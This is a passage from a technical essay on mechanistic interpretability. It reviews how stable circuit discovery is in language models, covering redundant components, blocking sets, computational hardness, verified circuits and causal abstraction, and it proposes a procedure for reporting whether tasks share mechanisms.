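The bootstrap figure for IOI in GPT-2 small corresponds to a detection rate of 0.8, so the example above is plausible. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for a stable circuit. That overlap corresponds to a detection rate of 0.89, at which a component would be found in all ten tasks only 31% of the time.

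Oddly, bootstrapping (redrawing the same examples with replacement) changed the circuits more than using new examples did. Méloux and colleagues suggest this is because the bootstrap mimics a small sample. But the bootstrap circuits were also much worse. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, their outputs differed from the full model's on 66% of examples, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Because the bootstrap circuits reproduce the model so poorly, their low overlap is weak evidence about its mechanism.

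Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small on individual examples, and found that an edge's effect typically varied between examples by about half its average. With EAP, the fast approximation that EAP-IG refines, the variation was often larger than the average. Averaging over many examples reduces this noise. If the variation equals the average, the error in a mean over 1,000 examples is about 3%. An error of that size matters only for edges close to the cut-off, but the circuit can still change a lot if there are many of them.

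The choice of settings can change a circuit even more. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small by varying the examples, the scoring method, the type of ablation and other choices. The most common edge, from MLP 10 to the output, was in 91.5% of them, so the strict intersection of all 330 is empty, even though the model and the task never changed.

Méloux and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the model has several valid circuits. Some of the variation could come from small samples or poor approximations, which better methods could reduce.

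### A more stable score

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of the instability to how EAP-IG calculates its scores. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a component's output between the two inputs by the average gradient. Their method, CEAP, divides that change into small steps, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step, and adds up the results.

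In an example from their proof, EAP-IG ranks two edges in the wrong order, while CEAP ranks them correctly. The first edge's signal rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. Its real effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67. EAP-IG gives 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, because it counts the large middle change even though the output doesn't respond at that step. The second edge's signal rises by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so both methods correctly give it a score of 1.

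Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the later-year task, in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. For each task they drew four separate samples of 1,000 examples and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped more than those found with EAP-IG, or about as much, but they were not consistently more faithful. They point out that ablating the excluded edges moves the network off the path along which CEAP calculated its scores.

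They also studied why the same circuit can score very well on most examples and very badly on a few. Their measure of error is |1 − faithfulness|, and on one sentence it reached about 80. The usual cause was a very small denominator, which is the change in the full model's metric between the contrasting and clean inputs. If that change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the error is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. If the changes are 0.4 and 0.2, the difference is the same but the error is 0.5.

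Wu and colleagues consider this variation mostly harmless and explain part of it by how strongly the model responds to each example. A strong response raises the scores of the top edges much more than the rest, while a weak one leaves the scores more evenly spread, so a circuit of fixed size captures less of the total. This matters for intersections because a search may miss more shared components on tasks where the model is less sure of the answer.

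### Changing the wording or the subtask

More data can't remove differences that come from the prompts. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences built from many templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost nothing.

This may be compatible with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after rewording, because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets and did not reword the agreement task. An average over a fixed mixture of templates can be stable even if each template uses different edges.

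Wu and colleagues conclude that models use redundant algorithms for different templates, and that it may be challenging to find one circuit for a whole task. The abstract in the conference listing of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says that finding one is impossible, which is more than the experiments show. The templates also differ in what the model has to do. The next verb has to agree with the last word in "The teachers the parent", but with a noun six words further back in "The senators like to watch television shows and".

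Wu and colleagues swapped these two sentences' circuits, which overlapped by 0.13. Their metric was the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch…" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The paper attributes the negative score to the circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction. But its test holds everything outside the circuit at its values from the contrasting sentence, which calls for the other verb form, so a circuit that transmitted nothing could also score below zero. The swap partly worked in one direction, so the two circuits aren't entirely separate mechanisms.

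Training sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, did not clearly increase the overlap between circuits for different templates. On a task of closing a quotation in computer code, this overlap was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in performance. Making the sparse models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but also between different tasks.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by ranking all edges by importance and comparing the rankings. A model is "circuit stable" on a task if the rankings for its subtasks are similar on average, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and ranked the edges for each subtask in Gemma 2 2B.

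Sun then linked every pair of subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. This produced about five families, including one where the first number is longer and one where the second is longer. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers also sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

All 64 subtasks joined into one group at a correlation of 0.4, which Sun takes as a sign that some components matter for arithmetic in general. That may be true, but the grouping doesn't prove it, because subtask 1 can resemble subtask 2, and subtask 2 can resemble subtask 3, without 1 and 3 having much in common. The correlations also need a baseline from repeated runs on a single subtask, since noise alone would keep them below 1.

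### Changing only how common the words are

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides such a baseline. It keeps the task fixed and changes only how often the task's tokens appeared in the model's training data. The model sees five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors and the same five tokens again, and then has to produce the target.

The researchers divided tokens into four frequency bands, matched them for length, and added a control condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three independent draws of examples for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The table shows how much circuits from the same band overlap, compared with circuits from different bands. It also shows the share of a full circuit's accuracy that remained when only the edges common to all five conditions were kept.

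| Model | Same band, new examples | Different bands | Accuracy kept by the common edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Changing the frequency band reduced the overlap between circuits by at most 0.032 more than drawing new examples from the same band did. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 between circuits found with different examples from the same band, and 0.37 between circuits from different bands. The overlap of 0.37 is therefore almost no evidence that the model handles rare words differently.

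The last column directly tests the intersection method, which does badly. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions keep only 14% of the accuracy, even though the conditions are all the same task. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover almost all of the accuracy in every model except the smallest, so the searches had found the missing edges, but not in every condition.

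The result also depends on what counts as shared. When the researchers kept every outgoing edge of the components in the common core, instead of only the common edges, accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 percentage points. The circuits overlap much more in their components than in the edges between them. But this test also restores many edges that the search had rejected.

The researchers next ran each circuit on the other bands' examples. In the four larger models, circuits were right on 88% to 96% of examples from their own band and 86% to 95% from the others. They also added the edges found for only one band to the common core. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and 73 points on the others, so the edges were not specialised for that band.

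Circuits transferred imperfectly between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands were right on 92% of examples from the two more common bands, but circuits for the more common bands were right on only 72% of examples from the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the circuits for rarer tokens having more edges. The asymmetry mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger. Circuits for that task also transferred well between bands.

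In another test, copying the residual stream at the last token from a run on one band into a run on another switched the larger models' output to the first run's answer at least 94% of the time. This shows that these models store the answer in a compatible form across bands. But the swap worked best in late layers, so the result is weaker evidence of how the models find the answer.

A control experiment suggests that the method can detect separate mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers in which one cue token meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "use a memorised table". In six models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

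The frequency circuits perform much the same function using different edges, but this doesn't prove that the model contains complete spare circuits. Deleting any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero. Edges found in only one condition tended to have scores near or below the cut-off, where small changes in the data determine which edges the search keeps. The researchers conclude that their evidence supports the view that the searches are unstable and that several subsets of edges can work. To show that the model has independent pathways, they would have to delete several circuits in a targeted way.

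### An apparent conflict

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead of the task's inputs and concluded that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, such as the search objective, the type of ablation, the contrasting sentences and the metric. All the settings came from published implementations. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%.

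Differences in circuit size explain some of this. About a third of the circuits had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%, and about 18% of all pairs had one circuit of each size.

Mahale's main evidence is that two circuits agreed on whether they got an example right only 60% of the time. Mahale corrected this for chance with Cohen's kappa:

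kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement was 0.015, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Mahale argues that circuits carrying out the same computation would succeed on the same examples.

Kappa can be close to zero even when both circuits work. Suppose each is right on 95% of examples and their errors are independent. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of examples, which is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Mahale's largest circuits are close to this case, with an accuracy of about 95% and an agreement of 92%. The smallest were right only 51% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, so comparing them can't show whether working circuits are interchangeable.

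The same calculation weakens a supporting result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where pairs of circuits in the larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Circuits with these accuracies would agree on 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a token | IOI |
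| What changed | Token frequency and examples | Search settings and examples |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88–96% in the larger models | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Agreement on single examples | 78–93% | 60% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 79–92% | 60% |
| Circuits swapped between conditions | Yes | No |

The two studies don't clearly conflict, because one shows that accurate circuits from a single method transfer between inputs, while the other shows that different methods can return very different circuits, many of which don't work. A fairer test of Mahale's conclusion would compare only accurate circuits of similar size and run each on inputs from the other's setting.

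Mahale's results also show that agreement between seeds can be misleading, because a researcher who changed only the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, would miss most of the disagreement. Mahale turned each circuit into a short description of its size and the layers it mostly used, such as "early layers, distributed". These descriptions differed for 73.2% of all pairs, 73.1% of pairs with the same seed, and 59.4% of pairs with the same metric.

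### Telling the causes apart

When the circuits for two tasks overlap little, the cause could be measurement error, the selection of different redundant copies for each task, or separate mechanisms. The table shows the results expected from each cause alone.

| Test | Measurement error | Redundant copies | Separate mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one task with new examples | Circuits differ, but less as the sample grows | Circuits may differ even with large samples | Circuits agree |
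| Repeat with the same examples and a new seed | Circuits agree, unless the search itself is noisy | Circuits may differ | Circuits agree |
| Swap the suspected mechanism between tasks | Task still works | Task still works | Task fails |
| Delete one task's mechanism from the full model | Task fails | Task still works | Task fails |

Repeated runs on one task should come first, because they provide the baseline for comparing tasks.

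Comparisons across random seeds need more care because the seed selects the examples in some studies and sets the starting point of the search in others. A search with no random steps, such as EAP-IG, always returns the same circuit for the same examples, so agreement between runs on the same examples doesn't rule out redundancy.

Checking which components appear together across runs can also help distinguish redundant copies from components the search sometimes misses. If A and B are copies and the search can keep only one, each run will contain exactly one of them. If both belong to the circuit and the search finds each independently with probability 0.8, 64% of runs will contain both, 32% only one, and 4% neither.

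Swapping whole circuits works when the conditions are versions of one task, such as versions that differ in token frequency. When the tasks themselves differ, researchers have to leave each task's own parts in place and swap only the suspected mechanism. In the toy network, {E, T₁, A} fails at task 2 because it lacks T₂, even if A could do the addition.

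## Criteria that could avoid these failures

In the toy network, A and B can each serve every task, unlike the task-specific parts. Finding only one circuit per task doesn't reveal this. Researchers could detect it by finding more circuits for each task, deleting groups of components, or comparing what the components do.

### Combining circuits for the same task

A union of one circuit per task usually includes both copies, but it also includes every Tᵢ. A researcher can exclude the Ts by taking the union of the circuits for each task separately, then intersecting these unions across tasks. In the toy network, the union of the two minimal circuits is {E, T₁, A, B} for task 1 and {E, T₂, A, B} for task 2. Their intersection is {E, A, B}, and subtracting a control task's circuit removes E, leaving {A, B}. This method resembles Chalmers's union, but it merges circuits that can do the same task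 instead of systems whose states always vary together.

A researcher who has only one circuit per task can test for substitutes by swapping components between the circuits. Suppose the circuits are {E, T₁, A} and {E, T₂, B}, and the first circuit still does task 1 when we replace A with B but fails when we replace T₁ with T₂. Then B can substitute for A on task 1, but T₂ can't substitute for T₁. For two circuits of 26 heads, this test takes at most 676 swaps, although we would have to swap a mechanism made of several heads as a group.

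A search can find every component of a capability without finding every circuit. If a capability has ten steps with two copies each, it has 1,024 minimal circuits, but two circuits that use different copies at every step together contain all 20 components. If the search chooses copies at random, ten circuits have a 98% chance of together containing all 20.

A union keeps every mistake that any of the searches makes. The 20 IOI circuits found with an overlap penalty together used 7,382 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Two random sets of that size would share about 1,700 edges, so a large overlap between two tasks' unions is weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless it is well above that number. The penalty also makes it more likely that the model doesn't use some of the circuits.

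### Counting how often a component appears

An option that takes less compute is to keep the components that appear in at least a set share of the tasks' circuits, rather than only those that appear in every circuit. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and the search picks one of two copies at random for each. Each copy appears in about ten circuits, while each Tᵢ appears in one. If we keep every component that appears in at least five circuits, we miss a given copy only 0.6% of the time.

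With ten copies, each appears in only two of the 20 circuits on average. To exclude the Ts, we have to require at least two appearances. Each copy has a 39% chance of falling short, so we would lose about four of the ten. With 20 copies, each appears in one circuit on average, as often as a task-specific part. More tasks would help, since with 100 tasks all ten copies would almost always pass the same threshold. But a search strongly biased towards A may hardly ever return B, however many tasks there are.

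Counting can also find separate mechanisms. If half of the tasks can use only A and the other half only B, both pass the threshold. But two redundant copies can produce the same counts, so the counts don't distinguish the two cases. Components that serve a common format can pass too. If six of the 20 tasks are multiple-choice questions, a component that produces the letter of the answer may appear in six circuits.

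In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping the edges found in most conditions recovered much of the accuracy that the strict intersection lost. But the conditions were versions of one task, so there were no task-specific parts to exclude.

### Blocking sets that tasks share

A blocking set is a set of components whose joint removal makes a task fail. Task i in the toy network fails if it loses E, if it loses Tᵢ, or if it loses both A and B. Its minimal blocking sets are therefore

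{E}, {Tᵢ} and {A, B}

Only {E} and {A, B} appear on every task's list. A control task that needs no addition has the minimal blocking sets {E} and {T꜀}, so we can discard {E}, which leaves {A, B}. This answer includes both copies and shows that they can replace each other, because neither is a blocking set by itself.

Each set has to be minimal for each task separately. For example, removing {T₁, T₂} makes both addition tasks fail but not the control. But removing T₁ alone is enough to make task 1 fail, so {T₁, T₂} isn't on either task's list.

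Circuits and blocking sets are two ways of recording the same information. Hadad and colleagues prove that, if adding components never stops a circuit from working, any smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set is a smallest working circuit. Likewise, any smallest set that shares a member with every working circuit is a smallest blocking set. In the toy network, taking one component from each of the blocking sets {E}, {T₁} and {A, B} gives {E, T₁, A} or {E, T₁, B}, which are the two minimal circuits.

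Whether there are fewer minimal circuits or minimal blocking sets depends on how the network is organised. A capability with ten steps and two copies of each has 1,024 minimal circuits but only ten minimal blocking sets, each consisting of both copies of one step. If the network instead has two complete pathways of ten steps that can't exchange parts, there are only two minimal circuits but 100 minimal blocking sets, since removing any one step from each pathway is enough to block the capability.

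Blocking sets solve the problem of redundancy but not that of multiple realisation. If task 1 can use only A and task 2 can use only B, then {A} is a minimal blocking set for task 1 and {B} is one for task 2, and the only minimal blocking set the tasks share is {E}. The table compares the results after subtracting the control task.

| Copies each task can use | Union within tasks, then intersection | Shared minimal blocking sets |
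|---|---|---|
| Either copy on both tasks | A and B | {A, B} |
| Only A on task 1, only B on task 2 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Either copy on task 1, only B on task 2 | B | Nothing |

In the last row, {A, B} blocks task 1 and {B} blocks task 2, so a researcher who looks only for identical blocking sets would miss that both tasks can use B. The researcher could avoid this by also accepting cases where one task's blocking set contains the other's.

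Opposing components cause a different problem. In the version of the toy network where N lowers the score, removing either A or B alone from the full network makes the task fail, so {A} and {B} look like separate blocking sets, which hides the redundancy. Hadad and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which every circuit that excludes the set must fail. {A} doesn't qualify, because {E, Tᵢ, B} works without it. But when adding components can hurt, checking this definition may require testing many smaller circuits instead of making one deletion.

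### The cost of exact answers

GPT-2 small has about half a million sets of up to three attention heads, and 17 million sets of four. Researchers can avoid testing them all by deleting a suspected mechanism, finding what takes over, deleting that too, and continuing until the model fails the task. They can then restore each deleted component in turn while leaving the others deleted. If the model can do the task again each time, the blocking set is minimal. This method finds one set at a time, so it can't show that no others exist.

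Adolfi and colleagues worked out how hard it is to answer such questions exactly for multilayer perceptrons. The table gives their results for a single input.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a working circuit with at most u neurons? | NP-complete |
| Can removing at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that shares a member with every working circuit? | NP-hard |
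| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set H? | coNP-complete, but feasible if H is small |
| Which circuit works, and which one of its neurons can it not lose? | Polynomial time |

Every known algorithm for an NP-hard problem has a running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty, and Adolfi and colleagues rule out several kinds of approximate answer to the questions about circuits, removals and sets that overlap every working circuit. Requiring a circuit to work on every possible input makes the search harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit then requires searching through the inputs.

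These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They also suggest translating the NP-complete questions into satisfiability problems, for which existing solvers often work well in practice.

The question about a given set H is the most useful one here. If a researcher suspects that ten heads can replace one another, they can test every combination with at most 1,024 deletions, though choosing which ten heads to test is harder.

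The easiest component to find is one that a particular circuit can't lose, but finding it is less useful. Suppose we remove components in a fixed order until the task fails. For a graph of 32,000 edges, a binary search takes about 15 tests to find a removal that turns success into failure. In the toy network, if we remove B, then T₂, then A, task 1 fails when we remove A. The search returns the circuit {E, T₁, A} and identifies A as a component that this circuit can't lose, although the full network can.

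### Circuits with guarantees

Most circuit searches test a circuit only on sampled inputs, so the circuit could still fail on a slightly different input. Hadad and colleagues address this with neural network verification, which uses software to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits. They connect a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance, for any input within a small distance of the examples.

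They tested this on small image classifiers, using neurons as components for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other three datasets. Only about 10% to 47% of the circuits found by sampling passed, depending on the dataset. The circuits found by the verified search always passed and were at most about three components larger on average. But the verified search took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took less than a second. Guaranteeing that the circuit also worked for a continuous range of replacement values took up to 90 minutes.

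Hadad and colleagues also used blocking sets of up to three components to look for the smallest circuits. Their algorithm lists these blocking sets, finds the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each, and checks whether that set works as a circuit. No circuit can be smaller than this set, so if it works, it is a smallest circuit. In some runs, a greedy search had already found a circuit of that size.

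Of the existing tools, this algorithm comes closest to what is needed to compare blocking sets. However, it can stop after finding one smallest circuit, and comparing tasks requires a complete list of minimal blocking sets. Verification is also still too slow for large language models.

### Testing a proposed mechanism

A circuit found with any criterion still needs testing. Researchers often check that a circuit contains nothing irrelevant by removing its components one at a time, but this test can miss irrelevant components. In an example from Niels and Iván's blog post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, component A does a task perfectly, and two other components always output −1 and +1, which cancel. Removing either of these two makes the output wrong, so every component of {A, −1, +1} looks necessary, although A works just as well alone.

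If the circuits for several tasks all include such a pair, their intersection will too. Each member of the pair would also look like a blocking set on every task. Subtracting a control task would remove the pair only if that task's answer depended on the same sum. Merging the pair into one component reveals the mistake, because removing the merged component changes nothing. The result therefore also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network.

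Hadad and colleagues call a circuit "locally minimal" if it fails after losing any single component, and "subset-minimal" if it fails after losing any group of them. {A, −1, +1} is only locally minimal. Repeated greedy removal guarantees local minimality, but it guarantees subset-minimality only with an extra assumption, for example that adding components never hurts. Also testing the removal of each pair would reveal the redundancy in {A, −1, +1}, and a circuit of 26 heads has only 325 pairs.

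Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often.
- Independence: after the circuit is deleted, the remaining model's score should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

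Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. The two from hand-programmed transformers largely behaved as expected. Of the four circuits found in trained models, one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and for choosing a later year passed none of the three tests. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% in the later-year circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Even so, both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real problem.

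In the toy network, {E, T₁, A} would pass all three tests. It does the task as well as the full network, and every part of it matters. Deleting it leaves a network that always fails, because the deletion also removes E and T₁. None of the tests would reveal B. A researcher has to delete A but keep E and T₁ to find out whether A has a substitute.

Specificity controls check for the opposite mistake of including parts that many tasks need. Deleting {A, B} should make the model fail both addition tasks but not tasks that don't involve addition. A control task with a different format from the addition tasks may fail to exclude components that only handle their format. A control that turns out to involve addition, such as counting objects in two boxes, could exclude A and B. Using several controls makes either mistake easier to notice.

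A specificity result is more convincing if it holds for more than one kind of ablation, because the amount of damage under a single kind can be misleading. When Shi and colleagues ablated by substituting values from contrasting inputs, ablating the IOI circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. This pattern disappeared when they substituted zeros.

### Same function, different components

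When task 1 can use only component A and task 2 only component B, no list of components will show that both perform addition. The researcher has to compare what A and B do, and causal abstraction is a formal way to do this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define when a system carries out a given algorithm.

The researcher first writes the algorithm as a set of variables that depend on one another, such as two numbers and their sum. In the simplest version, each of these variables gets its own group of components in the network, along with a rule for translating the group's activations into the variable's value. The network implements the algorithm if, for every permitted intervention i,

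τ(result of the network after i) = result of the algorithm after ω(i)

τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into the matching change to the algorithm. We get the same result whether we change the network and then translate its state, or translate its state first and then make the matching change to the algorithm.

One of their examples has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm sets P to 1 if x₁ = x₂, sets Q to 1 if x₃ = x₄, and outputs 1 if P = Q. The network has two hidden units with the values

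max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The two units' values are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they can stand for P. To test this, we run the network on 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match and the output is 1. We then copy in the two units' values from a run where x₁ and x₂ differ. In the algorithm, P changes to 0 while Q stays at 1, so the output should change to 0. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

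For the two addition tasks, the algorithm would have a variable for the sum, which A holds on task 1 and B holds on task 2. If we replace A's output on a task 1 problem with its output from a different problem, the answer should change to the different problem's sum, and the same should happen with B on task 2. If both replacements work, the tasks share a function even though they have no component in common. In the redundant network, the variable corresponds to A and B together, because replacing only A's output leaves the old sum in B.

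This test shows that A and B hold the same quantity, but not that they calculate it the same way. To tell a memorised table from digit-by-digit addition, we need a more detailed algorithm with a variable for the carried digit. If swapping part of B changes the carry, and nothing in A has the same effect, A and B probably use different methods.

### When matching becomes too easy

The result also depends on which translations we allow. Some translation is reasonable, because A and B may write the sum in different directions of the residual stream. But a powerful enough translation can compute the sum itself. If A stored only the numbers 7 and 5, a translation could add them and pass 12 to the rest of task 2, and A would seem to be an adder.

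*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is a general problem. If the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. This is mainly because different inputs usually produce different activations, so a translation can identify the input from the activations and calculate whatever value the algorithm requires.

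The same problem appeared in experiments. With non-linear translations, randomly initialised language models reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on IOI, although they had learned nothing. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched the IOI algorithm but could not do the task.

Restricting translations to linear functions avoids the general result, but researchers have evidence that models store some information non-linearly, so the restriction can miss real matches. It also isn't a complete safeguard for arithmetic, because adding two numbers is a linear operation. If a network stores each number as a distance along its own direction, a linear translation can add them even if the network doesn't.

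A randomly initialised network is therefore a useful control here, as it is for circuit searches. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity needed may be more informative than the accuracy alone. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging such matches by how well they help predict and explain generalisation. In the addition example, a researcher could fit the translation on some sums and test it on others.

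### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Causal abstraction requires a proposed algorithm, which may be hard to write down for a broad capability. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement. Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can then test for equivalence without knowing what either interpretation is.

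Their method makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then asks whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where "close" means that a linear function can convert one into the other with little error. Each round makes this comparison once for each model. If s is the number of times a model is closer to its own variant and n is the number of rounds, the score is

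congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If the comparison could go either way, s/n is about 1 and congruity is close to 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They programmed six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On IOI, where earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models, congruity averaged 0.73 within GPT-2, 0.92 within Pythia, and 0.13 between the two families.

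They also compared two tasks in GPT-2, which is closer to what the intersection method tries to do. The tasks were naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence, which they had expected to depend more on grammar. The 0.48 is a useful baseline because a moderate score doesn't establish a shared mechanism for any particular kind of token.

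The method has a weakness in networks with redundancy because it relies on a circuit search to decide which components it can safely alter. If the search keeps A and leaves out B, the variants may alter a mechanism that the intact model uses. A high score also doesn't show which components the tasks share, or whether they share one step or a whole mechanism.

Loose matching is a risk here too. If the interpretation is only that the input produces the right output, and any translation is allowed, every circuit that does the task implements it, so all of them count as equivalent. At the other extreme, if the interpretation is the full circuit and only one exact translation is allowed, only an identical circuit will match. Sun and Toneva describe this as a trade-off between equivalence and compression, where compression is how much detail an interpretation leaves out.

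### Whether there is one right explanation

Researchers disagree about whether a network has a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it does. They hold that the computations a network has learned are already an explanation of its behaviour, which they call the "ur-explanation". In their account, a researcher's explanation can give the same outputs as the network and still be unfaithful, because faithfulness depends on how closely its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer.

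Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for "one true decomposition". They point out that biologists explain living things in terms of organs, cells and molecules, and that none of these levels is the only real one. They would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and change the network's behaviour, so the best division may depend on their purpose.

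The two views are closer on redundancy than they look. Williams and colleagues mainly defend using different levels of description, such as neurons and attention heads. That doesn't make it arbitrary whether an account includes B. An account with only A predicts that deleting A will stop addition, while one that also includes B predicts that it won't. An experiment can show which is right, and someone who cares only about prediction and control should prefer the second account for this purpose.

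Even with a unique target, how much detail an explanation should leave out depends partly on what it is for. A complete copy of the network would match every activation without helping anyone understand it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that compress the network's behaviour in a way people can understand. Their view allows a capability to have more than one mechanism. The one correct explanation of the toy network would include both A and B.

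### Reporting the result

An empty intersection could lead to three different conclusions: "no shared components", "no shared function" or "not determined". The first two are separate claims, and a researcher could reach them as follows:

1. Repeat the search on each task with new examples. If circuits for different tasks overlap about as much as repeated circuits for one task, report "not determined" unless the later steps settle the matter.
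2. For each task, delete the suspected mechanism from the full model and look for substitutes. List the minimal blocking sets up to a stated size, and check which of them also stop the control tasks.
3. If the addition tasks have no blocking sets in common beyond those of the controls, and no task's set contains another's, report "no shared components". State the size of the components, the type of ablation, the threshold for failure and the largest set tested.
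4. Swap the suspected mechanisms' outputs between tasks. Limit the translation in advance, test it on new problems, and try the same procedure on a randomly initialised model. If the swap works only in the trained model, the tasks share a function, even if step 3 found no shared components.
5. If the swap fails, check that the same kind of swap works between different problems within each task. Report "no shared function" only if it does and there is also positive evidence that the mechanisms compute different things. Otherwise, report "not determined", because the translation may have been too limited.
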